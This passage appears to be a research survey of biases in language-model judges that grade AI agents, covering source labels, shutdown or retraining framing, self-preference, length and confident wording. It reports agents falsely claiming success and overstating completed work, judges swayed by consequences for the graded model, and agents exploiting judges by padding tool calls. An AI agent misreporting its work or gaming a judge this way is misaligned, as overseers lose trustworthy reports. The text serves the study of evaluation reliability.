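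People respond to labels as well. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of two passages better matched the intended style. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage.

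| | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Both groups preferred whatever they believed a human had written, and the models did so far more strongly. The effect persisted when the labels were only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. It is less clear whether models are generally more suggestible than people. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels biased people more than models when they judged logical fallacies. Judging literary style is also highly subjective, so the 34-point effect there is a poor guide to whether a judge will notice a missing refund.

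### Versions, earlier scores and consequences

Training stage is the label that matters most in a before-and-after comparison, but the experiments have tested only similar labels. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six older models choose between two responses, one labelled as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), and then swapped the labels. Most of the models favoured whichever response was labelled new. On factual questions, the swap changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first response by 30 percentage points. On creative writing, the effect ranged from 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku.

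A date of 1950 differs from an earlier checkpoint. It might be a sensible reason to doubt an answer to a factual question, but it is a poor reason to prefer one short story to another. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a case closer to a training stage, "refinement-aware bias", in which a judge rates the same text differently when told it is an improved draft. Popov included a "_v2" file name in a second experiment, on 90 AI-written texts, but gives no separate estimate for it.

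A judge may also be told that a piece of work is a revision and how the last attempt scored. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave eight judges 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt included a note that called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it had no bearing on the text's quality. With this note, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate was 22 percentage points lower than without it, and GPT-4.1's was 14 points lower. The pass rates of two of the Llama models showed no clear change. Calling the text a revision without giving a score generally had a less negative effect.

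A judge can rate work more favourably when it is labelled "newer" and less favourably when it is labelled "revised after a low score", so a developer can't assume that a judge who knows the training stage will favour the trained agent.

Telling a judge the consequences of its verdict can also affect the verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four versions of the instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One version mentioned no consequences. The other three added that low scores would lead to the evaluated model's retraining, that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

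The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks, which supplied most of the responses, was 9.8 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rated 33.1% of borderline-harmful responses unsafe with no consequences mentioned and 23.3% with the release mentioned. Gupta and colleagues had expected this warning to make judges stricter. Some shifts on the third benchmark, MT-Bench, were larger, but each is based on 80 responses or fewer. The typical shift was much smaller. Averaged over the two safety benchmarks, each judge became 0.3 to 2.6 points more lenient, depending on the consequence.

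The paper divides the safety results into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, benchmark, type of response and consequence. It reports that the shift was zero or towards leniency in 58 of them, but its detailed results show 56, including ten with no shift. Of the other 62 cells, 46 moved towards leniency and 16 towards strictness. That is still lopsided, but the cells are not independent, because the same responses and baseline verdicts recur across the three consequences.

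Leniency sometimes corrected the judges' errors. With no consequences mentioned, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly called 10% of the plainly safe responses in one benchmark unsafe, and mentioning any one of the three consequences cut this to 7.3%. In the terms of the previous section, mentioning consequences tended to raise both s and f. The judges are older open models giving safety verdicts, so a newer model checking whether an agent finished a task might behave differently.

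In a before-and-after comparison, it matters whether the consequences of a low score apply to both arms. If a judge is told that all low-scoring agents will be retrained, it may loosen its standards equally for both. That can shrink or enlarge a real gain, but it can't create one when the two arms contain the same kinds of runs. If the judge is told that a low score will get the new version rejected, it may be lenient only toward that version, which could create a false gain.

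Reading the judge's explanations would not reliably reveal these effects. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 reasoning traces from the DeepSeek-R1 judge for words about retraining, shutdown, release or stakes, and found none. In Marioriyad and colleagues' creative-writing test, four of the six judges never mentioned the date, including Claude 3 Haiku, whose choices depended on it most. Telling the judge to disregard the information is not a reliable fix either. When Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with one judge on one task, it did not reduce the note's effect on scores. The simplest remedy is to withhold the information from the judge.

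### From labelled texts to agent runs

None of these experiments involved grading agent runs labeled by training stage. The argument that such labels would affect grades depends on several premises, some much better supported than others.

1. Judges change their verdicts on identical work when they learn something irrelevant about its source. The experiments show this directly, for people and for models, although the size varies from almost nothing to tens of points.
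2. The effect is larger when the evidence leaves room for judgement. Gupta and colleagues found the largest shifts on borderline responses, and Kapetanovic and colleagues found the smallest on code review. In Hróbjartsson and colleagues' trials, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but this difference could easily be chance.
3. Many agent runs leave that kind of room. A market scan does, but a refund doesn't if the judge can query the database.
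4. "After training" affects a judge in the way that "new", "Claude" or "AI-authored" does. This is a guess by analogy, and the analogies point in different directions.
5. The effect survives in a long record. Most of the texts in these experiments were short, while a run may contain hundreds of tool calls. Hard evidence in the tool results might leave a label little to decide. But a judge who skims a very long record might rely on the label more.

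The first three premises are enough reason to suspect an unblinded comparison whenever the verdict needs judgement. Predicting how large the error will be and which agent it will favour also requires the fourth and fifth premises, and nobody has good grounds for such a prediction yet.

Even a small effect could matter. A developer might grade 100 runs from each of two agents, using a judge that passes six more of the trained agent's failures because it knows the training stage. The judge would have changed only 3% of the 200 verdicts, the same share as in the median medical trial, but added six percentage points to the apparent gain. This example is not an estimate, because doctors who assess wounds may be more or less suggestible than a model that reads tool calls.

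No published experiment seems to test the fourth premise on agent runs. Researchers do compare runs by training stage. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), for example, pairs 4,000 runs per checkpoint on 500 software tasks with runs from the neighbouring stages. But its main outcome is whether the agent's code change resolves the issue, which software tests can determine, so a judge's expectations have little effect on the result. It does not test how knowing the checkpoint's name would affect a judge's verdicts.

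The missing experiment would need no new training or runs. A researcher could take stored runs with known outcomes and have the same judge grade each one with the true stage label, with the wrong label and with no label. The label effect is the difference between the pass rates under "after" and "before" on the trained agent's failures. The same comparison on its successes would show whether the label also changes s.

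## Self-preference: when a model judges its own work

After a model's name is deleted from a run, the run still shows that model's habits of phrasing and formatting. A judge may respond to those habits, especially if they are its own. The same model often does a task and then assesses the result. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding agents that review their own changes to a program.

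Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own work higher than the work's quality warrants, so measuring it requires an estimate of that quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the probability that a judge picks its own answer over another model's as σ(δ + b). Here δ is the real difference in quality, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ). Self-preference is the average, over many questions, of

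σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

Nobody can observe δ directly, so the researchers had three other models vote on each pair and treated the result as the deserved win rate. Human annotators agreed with this "gold judgment" on 74 of 100 sampled pairs.

Without the correction, it is easy to misidentify which judges favour their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B and chose its own 52.3% of the time, while Llama, judging the same pairs, chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. Qwen's answers won 54.5% of the time under the gold judgment, so if anything Qwen underrated them, even though comparing the two judges alone suggests that it slightly favoured itself.

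### What self-preference is easily confused with

A strong model is often right to prefer its own work. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on maths, factual and coding questions with checkable solutions. In maths pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

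Both figures can be true because Qwen was rarely the wrong one. Suppose it is right in 965 of 1,000 such pairs and votes for itself in 920 of them, and is wrong in the other 35 and votes for itself in 30. Then 97% of its votes for itself are correct (920 of 950), but it also votes for itself in 86% of the pairs where it is wrong (30 of 35). For grading agent runs, the 86% is more worrying because it resembles a high false accept rate on the judge's own failures. A developer who looks only at the 97% would conclude that the model can safely grade itself.

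A judge may also favour work by other models from the same maker. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that GPT-4 may prefer the output of systems built on GPT-4 even when human assessors see no real difference in quality. It suggests reserving one model family for evaluation and keeping it out of the systems under test. This may not be enough, because different makers train their models on overlapping data.

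Finally, a judge may react to a statement that the work is its own, whether or not that is true. This is a label effect, so blinding removes it.

### Two explanations from 2024

Researchers still argue about two mechanisms, both of which date from 2024, and the original evidence comes from models that are now old. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed self-recognition, in which the judge can tell that a text is its own and scores it higher for that reason. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could identify their own text with some accuracy, without special training. In an online summary, they add that all three models they tested were best at telling their own summaries from human-written ones, and also showed the strongest self-preference in that comparison. According to Chae and colleagues, they also found that self-preference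 rose in line with a model's ability to recognise its own text.

That correlation has another possible explanation. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) point out in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* that a model may consider a certain style good and therefore write in it, much as a person might imitate an admired author. Its taste would then lead it to reward the same style in anyone's work.

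Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed familiarity instead. As Khullar and colleagues summarise their paper, judges give higher scores to text with lower perplexity, and a model's own text has low perplexity for that model. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token. A model writes by choosing tokens it considers probable, so its own writing rarely surprises it. A judge of this kind wouldn't need to recognise anything, and it would also favour relatives that write as it does.

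Chen, Wang and colleagues tested whether style matters by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in each pair in the same lively style. Llama-3.1-8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Recognition, taste and familiarity explain this result about equally well, because rewriting disturbs the cues each depends on. None of the three requires a name on the work, which may be why judges in Ansari and colleagues' medical rankings still favoured their own answers when the names were hidden.

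### How much of the effect is real

Small models look extremely biased toward their own answers when measured against gold judgments. Chen, Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models compare their own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen2.5-0.5B favored its own answers by 41.7 points more than the gold judgments did, and Qwen2.5-14B by only 2.1 points more. They concluded that developers should use larger models as judges.

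Random judging can explain the figure for the smallest model. Suppose its answers deserve to win 8% of comparisons against a far stronger opponent, but it picks winners at random. It will choose its own answers 50% of the time and appear to have a self-preference of 42 percentage points, although it has none.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this problem in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, then found other models whose answers were also worse than the reference. The judge compared each of these answers with the reference. Self-preference is the probability that the judge votes for its own worse answer minus the probability that it votes for another model's.

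The control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they measured when they repeated four earlier studies, using 37,448 comparisons in all. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remainder is far from evenly spread, though, as these results for Qwen2.5 models on general requests show:

| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess |
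|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model was indeed choosing at random. The largest made far fewer mistakes, but it voted for its own bad answers more than twice as often as for other models' bad answers, and over half of its apparent self-preference remained after the control. The control therefore reverses the order of the models by self-preference. Larger judges are still more accurate, but self-preference accounts for more of their remaining error.

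An average can hide self-preference in individual judges. On maths problems, the control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 98.8%. But seven of the 11 judges had reductions of more than 100%, meaning that they voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often than for their own. These judges offset others such as Qwen2.5-72B, which still had a self-preference of 20 points, measured on only 20 problems.

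The control might remove too much. The models tested include several sizes from the same families, so some of the substitute answers may have come from the judge's own family. Any preference for that family would then count as ordinary error. But the results held when Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, which makes it less likely that the judge's own mistakes were just more plausible.

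For a developer, a judge's other errors can matter as much as self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong maths answers 54% of its vote and other models' wrong answers 34%. Without self-preference, it would still vote for wrong answers about a third of the time on these problems. A model grading its own failures is judging tasks it couldn't do, and whatever caused it to fail may also keep it from seeing what went wrong.

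Longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-preference either. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favored their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before voting. But with the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped in some cases and tended to increase self-preference in Qwen models.

Most of this evidence concerns short answers by models from 2024. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) covers conversations that are closer to agent runs. Seven models handled complaints from a simulated customer over several turns, and four of them scored the conversations from 1 to 5 for how fairly the agent had treated the customer. The researchers put the scores on a common scale and compared each judge's score with the average of the other three. Every judge was most generous to its own conversations,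 by 0.27 standard deviations for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5.

Poor discrimination between good and bad work could also explain some of the 0.27, but not much. A judge that barely separates the two will be relatively generous to every weak agent, and Llama was one of the weaker agents. Llama did mark down the two strongest agents by about 0.2, but it gave the other two weak agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, only 0.04 and 0.06 more than the other judges did.

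The bias did not change which agent ranked first. All four judges, including DeepSeek, put GPT-5 first and DeepSeek second. However, the seven agents differed widely in quality. The difference between one agent before and after training may be much smaller, and a bias of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations could then determine which version scores higher.

Some models are biased against their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 100 requests from 20 models and used scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to pair answers of nearly equal quality. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs in both orders. They measured bias as how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline of how often it chose a given answer in both orders when both answers were by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose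 its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a difference of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a difference of −0.23. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three were close to zero.

A score near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is unbiased. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001 because it almost never chose the same answer in both orders, regardless of which model wrote it. The baseline also doesn't fully remove the effect of a judge's general taste, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. It averages over many other models' answers, so a judge that likes bulleted lists in anyone's work, and writes more of them than most, would still appear to favour itself. The claim that the answers are equal in quality rests on the judgment of two language models. Human experts agreed with that judgment about 80%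 of the time in a set of deliberately close cases.

The average self-preference in recent models may well be small, but it varies widely between judges, and some score their own work too low rather than too high. A developer therefore can't correct for it by subtracting a general figure.

### Judging choices instead of prose

To separate authorship from writing style, Chae and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, gave the judges no model-written text. They started with 200 one-sentence story ingredients, each describing an event, character, setting or style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose the 20 ingredients they considered most useful for a story. Each model did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections.

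All selections drew on the same sentences, so phrasing could not reveal which model made a selection. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the selections most similar to it still identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

In the first experiment, each of the ten models judged all 300 selections three times without information about their source, for a total of 9,000 evaluations. The models gave scores from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much the ingredients depended on each other, and whether the story seemed worth telling.

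Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than the others. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than the rest.

The researchers then estimated how many extra points judges gave their own selections, after adjusting for each judge's strictness, the overall quality of each model's selections, and the quality of the particular selection. The estimate was 0.181 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23) with all ten judges, and 0.003 points (−0.05 to 0.06) without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

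Those two judges had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores in every category. A judge that gives nearly everything a 5 or a 6 will give its own selections those scores too. If other judges consider those selections poor, the analysis counts the difference as self-preference, which is the same problem as with a judge that tosses a coin.

Excluding judges can look like a way to get a preferred result, so Chae and colleagues also analysed all ten and let the effect differ from judge to judge. The average was still 0.18, but the confidence interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44. The effect varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections by several tenths of a point while others mark theirs down, so an average of 0.003 does not show that any particular judge is free of self-preference.

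Chae and colleagues take the result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But familiarity in Wataoka and colleagues' sense depends on how probable the wording is, and every model's selections used the same wording here, which weakens the argument. The experiment suggests that judges don't favor their own selections on average when nothing in the text reveals who made them. Agent runs contain a lot of the model's own prose, so they give a judge much more to respond to.

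The second experiment added labels. For each judge, the researchers matched 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had scored almost identically when blind. The judge then scored each selection again under two labels, as "your own selection" and as one made by "another language model". Half of the labels were false, and none named a model.

| | Described as the judge's own | Described as another model's |
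|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The stated author changed scores by about 0.43 points, and the real author made almost no difference. All ten judges scored selections described as their own higher than the others. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised the selections described as their own and lowered the others. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised those described as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered the others, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered the others more.

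The real author was bound to matter little here, because the matching selected work that the judge had already scored equally. The matching does not explain the effect of describing work as the judge's own. That effect also appeared, though smaller, when the ten models judged 90 research proposals on a scale from 1 to 10. Calling a proposal the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

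### Rating work in the same conversation

If a judge has just produced the work in the same conversation, the conversation already shows that the work is its own. Khullar and colleagues had models write patches for real software issues from the SWE-bench collection and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. SWE-bench's tests then showed which patches worked.

When the model rated its patch in a fresh conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single turn. This means the model ranked a broken patch above a working one about 1 time in 100 in a fresh conversation, and about 11 times in 100 in a single turn.

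Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so with a fixed pass mark the false accept rate would rise the most. Lack of knowledge can't be the main reason, because the model separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly in a fresh conversation.

An agent that ends its run with "I've fixed the bug" is judging its own work under the least favourable of these conditions. Asking it "are you sure?" in the next message is only slightly better. Copying the record into a new conversation and asking for a verdict there takes little effort, although the judge will still have the agent's preferences and gaps in knowledge.

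Self-grading can also distort before-and-after comparisons, because training changes the judge along with the agent. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's excess preference for its own answers was 25.6 points before its maker's post-training and 0.2 points afterwards. In a hypothetical example, an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks both before and after training, and passes 95% of its successes both times. If training makes it a better judge, so that it passes 20% of its failures instead of 45%, its self-reported success rate falls from 65% to 50%. The developer would see a 15-point drop even though the agent does its tasks as well as before.

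### When the judge is an earlier checkpoint

A developer can avoid changing judges by having one version of the agent, such as the checkpoint from before training, grade both arms. That checkpoint wrote the "before" runs. Whether its self-preference extends to the "after" runs depends on what causes that preference.

If self-preference comes from how the judge identifies itself, the prompt may determine which model it favours. Lehr and colleagues asked models to write the name of one of two AI systems after each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of its pairings when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, and in 0.2% when the prompt identified it as Gemini. With no identity in the prompt, it showed no clear preference. Word association is very different from grading a run, but the result suggests that a checkpoint might treat the trained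 agent's work as its own if the two share a product name.

If the cause is familiarity, the answer depends on how training changed the agent's writing, and it can be surprising. Imagine that the earlier checkpoint opens its reports with phrase A 60% of the time and phrase B 40% of the time. Its average surprise at its own openings, measured in bits, is

−(0.6 · log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 · log₂ 0.4) = 0.97.

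If the trained agent always uses phrase A, the checkpoint's average surprise at the agent's openings is −log₂ 0.6 = 0.74 bits, which is lower than its average surprise at its own openings. If the agent always uses phrase B, the average is −log₂ 0.4 = 1.32 bits, which is higher. So a judge that rewards familiar text could favour the trained agent over itself when training has made the agent more uniform, or penalise the agent when training has taught it new habits.

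In Ng and colleagues' complaint conversations, GPT-5 scored GPT-4o about the same as the other judges did (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations) and GPT-4o mini slightly lower (−0.12). These results don't settle whether a judge favors another checkpoint from its own training run, because these are separate models released at different times, while two checkpoints from one run may differ very little.

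A judge that shares an agent's gaps in knowledge may miss the agent's errors even if it doesn't recognize the work as its own. When an earlier checkpoint grades the trained agent, many of the tasks the agent still fails are likely to be ones the checkpoint couldn't do either. On those, the checkpoint may accept a wrong result because it would have produced the same one.

The choice of checkpoint as judge can determine whether training appears to help or hurt. Suppose training changed nothing and both versions succeed on 40% of tasks. Suppose also that either version, as judge, passes 95% of successes, 30% of its own failures and 20% of the other version's failures. Each version would then report a 56% success rate for itself and 50% for the other. Training would appear to lower the success rate by six points if the earlier checkpoint is the judge, and to raise it by six points if the trained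 agent is. Blinding would not help if the judge is responding to the runs themselves.

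## Length, confident wording and false claims of completion

A judge may also give a better grade for features that any agent's work can have, such as a long report or a claim that everything is done, whether or not the work succeeded.

Verbosity bias is a judge's preference for longer work beyond what the reference grade supports. In a side-by-side comparison, it is

P(judge prefers the longer one) − P(reference grade prefers the longer one),

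measured on the same pairs. For a pass-or-fail judge, the equivalent is a pass rate that rises with length among runs with the same reference grade, for example among failures only.

When a run is longer for a good reason, whether a judge's preference for it counts as bias depends on the reference grade. Suppose two agents issue the same refund, and the second then looks up the booking to confirm it. If the reference grade depends only on the database, both runs get the same grade, and a consistent preference for the longer one is bias. Experts who value checking would grade the longer run higher, so by their grades the judge is right. Now suppose neither refund went through, and the second agent looked up the wrong booking and reported success. A judge that passes this run more readily because it contains a check is biased by either standard.

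### Longer answers

Zheng and colleagues reported verbosity bias in the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench. A year later, Dubois and colleagues proposed length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve LLM judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the judges preferred the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and the people did in 60.2%. The gap averaged 4.7 points, but it was 11.3 for GPT-4o mini, 3.7 for GPT-5 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On English answers, GPT-5 chose the longer one less often than people did.

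For overall quality, the excess was −0.2 points when the answers' lengths differed by less than a quarter, and 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. A preference for length would produce this pattern, but longer answers also differ in content, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Human verdicts are the baseline, so if people also overrate long answers, the excess understates the judges' bias.

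Padding an answer isolates the effect of length better. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) made good answers longer and worse by appending repeated sentences. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the padded version in 7.5% of English trials and 25% of Hindi ones, though there were only 40 such trials per language. KC also damaged answers in other ways, such as by changing numbers. Across all kinds of damage, the judge chose the worse answer in 18.5% of English trials and 16.5% of Hindi ones, so padding misled it less often than the average flaw in English but more often in Hindi.

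### What length means in an agent run

A run can be long because the agent took many steps, wrote a lot at each step, or finished with a long report. KC defines trajectory-length bias as how often a judge prefers a run with needlessly repeated steps to the same run without them, but reports no results for agents. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes a related "effort bias", in which judges treat more tool use as more helpful. An agent could exploit this by calling tools it doesn't need.

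*WorldBench* (2026) tested nine models and found that success generally fell as runs got longer, probably in part because an agent that is stuck keeps trying. A judge that takes length as a sign of success would then tend to favor runs that are more likely to have failed.

Length can also make runs harder or easier to judge without making judges prefer longer or shorter ones. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, judges became less accurate on long runs, especially when they had to compare two full runs side by side. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found that accuracy tended to rise with length, because most of its long runs were obvious failures by agents that had drifted off task. A developer whose agent takes more steps after training can't tell from these results whether judging will get harder, because that depends on whether the extra steps are careful work or wandering.

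### Claims of success in customer service

Advani measured how often agents falsely claim success and whether judges notice. The study covers 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 8,146 passed the benchmark's own check and 1,730 failed.

To sort the failures, Advani searched the closing messages for phrases. "Successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, and "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person counted as an honest failure. This produced 616 false successes, distributed very unevenly:

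| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state of the system, so a false claim is harder to sustain. That may explain the 3%, but telecom is the only domain where the customer can do this, and it differs from the other domains in more ways than this one.

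Advani then gave 295 runs to five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The runs included roughly equal numbers of false successes, honest failures and real successes. The table shows how well the judges' verdicts and stated confidence separated false successes from real ones, measured by AUROC.

| What the judge received | Average AUROC | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
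| Full run, plain question | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Run without its closing message | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Full run and a checklist | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Only user requests, tool calls and tool results | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Full run, with instructions to review it turn by turn | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Full run and the official task specification (three judges) | 0.56 | 0.63 |

No combination reached 0.65. Even the specification helped little, although it listed the actions the agent should have taken.

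Advani argues that judges mistake confident language for evidence. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B scored runs with assertive wording 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs in which the agent admitted failure. This gap alone proves little, because an agent that says it couldn't issue a refund usually hasn't issued one, and a good judge should mark it down. Advani's rewriting test is more informative, because confident wording changed some verdicts even though the tool calls stayed the same.

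Removing the confident closings raised the average AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.56, a change that chance could easily produce with about 200 runs, so the closings can't fully explain the judges' errors. The judges probably also failed to work out from the tool results what had happened.

Advani got better results than the judges with a much simpler method, a classifier trained on the words and word pairs in closing messages. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. The comparison somewhat favoured the classifier, because it had learned from labelled examples and the judges had none. Its AUROC also fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. In a before-and-after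 comparison, a classifier that has learned the old agent's phrases may miss false successes that the new agent words differently.

### What the labels count as false

A human annotator agreed with the phrase-matching labels in 91.5% of 200 cases. But the labels describe how the agent ended the conversation, not whether the action it mentioned took place. Suppose an agent cancels a booking that the airline's policy forbids it to cancel, and truthfully reports the cancellation. The final database is wrong and the message contains a claim of success, so the run counts as a false success. The tool results don't contradict the agent, so a judge could fail the run only by knowing the policy. Advani does not report how many of the 616 runs are like this.

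*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports 11 τ²-bench runs in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a database change the policy did not allow. An LLM judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the prompt, even when it had the policy or the complete transcript. A stronger judge passed six. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs. Eleven runs is a small sample, but the result suggests that extra information can make a judge stricter without making it much better at telling good runs from bad ones.

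A simple rule that needs no language model also caught all 11. Somebody has to specify in advance whether the task calls for a change, and the rule compares that with whether one occurred.

Coding agents' false claims can also be partly true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 (69.3%) of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated what the work had achieved. In one example, an agent announced that all tasks were complete after two relevant tests had passed, but its code sometimes stopped before creating the database indexes that the task required. A judge who sees the passing tests has real evidence for the claim, but not enough to conclude that the work is complete.

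### The same question without a closing message

AppWorld avoids phrase matching because its agents report the result in a status field. Advani collected 1,879 failed runs that included this report, all by older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The agent had written "success" in 75.8% of them. This figure excludes two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish, because their reports carry no information.

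Three judges then saw 100 false successes and 100 honest failures as sequences of calls to the apps, with no closing message. The best AUROC was 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.37 with the calls alone and 0.27 when it also had the task and a checklist. Advani concludes that judges treat long, complex sequences of calls as evidence of completion.

The replication shows that false success doesn't depend on conversational wording, but it is much weaker evidence about judges, because every run in the set had failed. A perfect judge would have marked all 200 as failures and, if it was equally confident each time, scored an AUROC of 0.5. A judge that scored 0.54 could therefore have caught every failure.

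Length is also a doubtful explanation. On the easiest tasks, false successes averaged 23 calls and honest failures averaged 37, so a preference for length should have counted against the false successes. Adding redundant calls to the same run, as KC proposes, would be a better test.

### Newer judges

Most of Advani's judges are now old, and newer ones have done better on similar conversations, though not consistently. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 as its main judge on τ²-bench. The judge's AUROC was 0.73 when it was given the tool calls and the goal, and was instructed to consider the policy and whether the agent resolved the task. Its AUROC was 0.49 when it was given neither the tool calls nor the goal and rated how satisfied a customer would feel.

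The 0.73 isn't directly comparable with Advani's ceiling of 0.65, because the 0.73 covers all failures, including honest ones, which are easier to spot. Bodhwani and colleagues also asked three people to rate 150 conversations without knowing the outcomes. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations the panel found satisfying. The failure rate in the whole sample was almost the same, at 57.3%, so the panel's satisfaction didn't indicate whether the agent had done the job.

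*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested four newer judges on 1,240 conversations from the original τ-bench. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failures. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted roughly a quarter of the failures and rejected roughly a quarter of the successes. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of the failures but rejected 79% of the successes.

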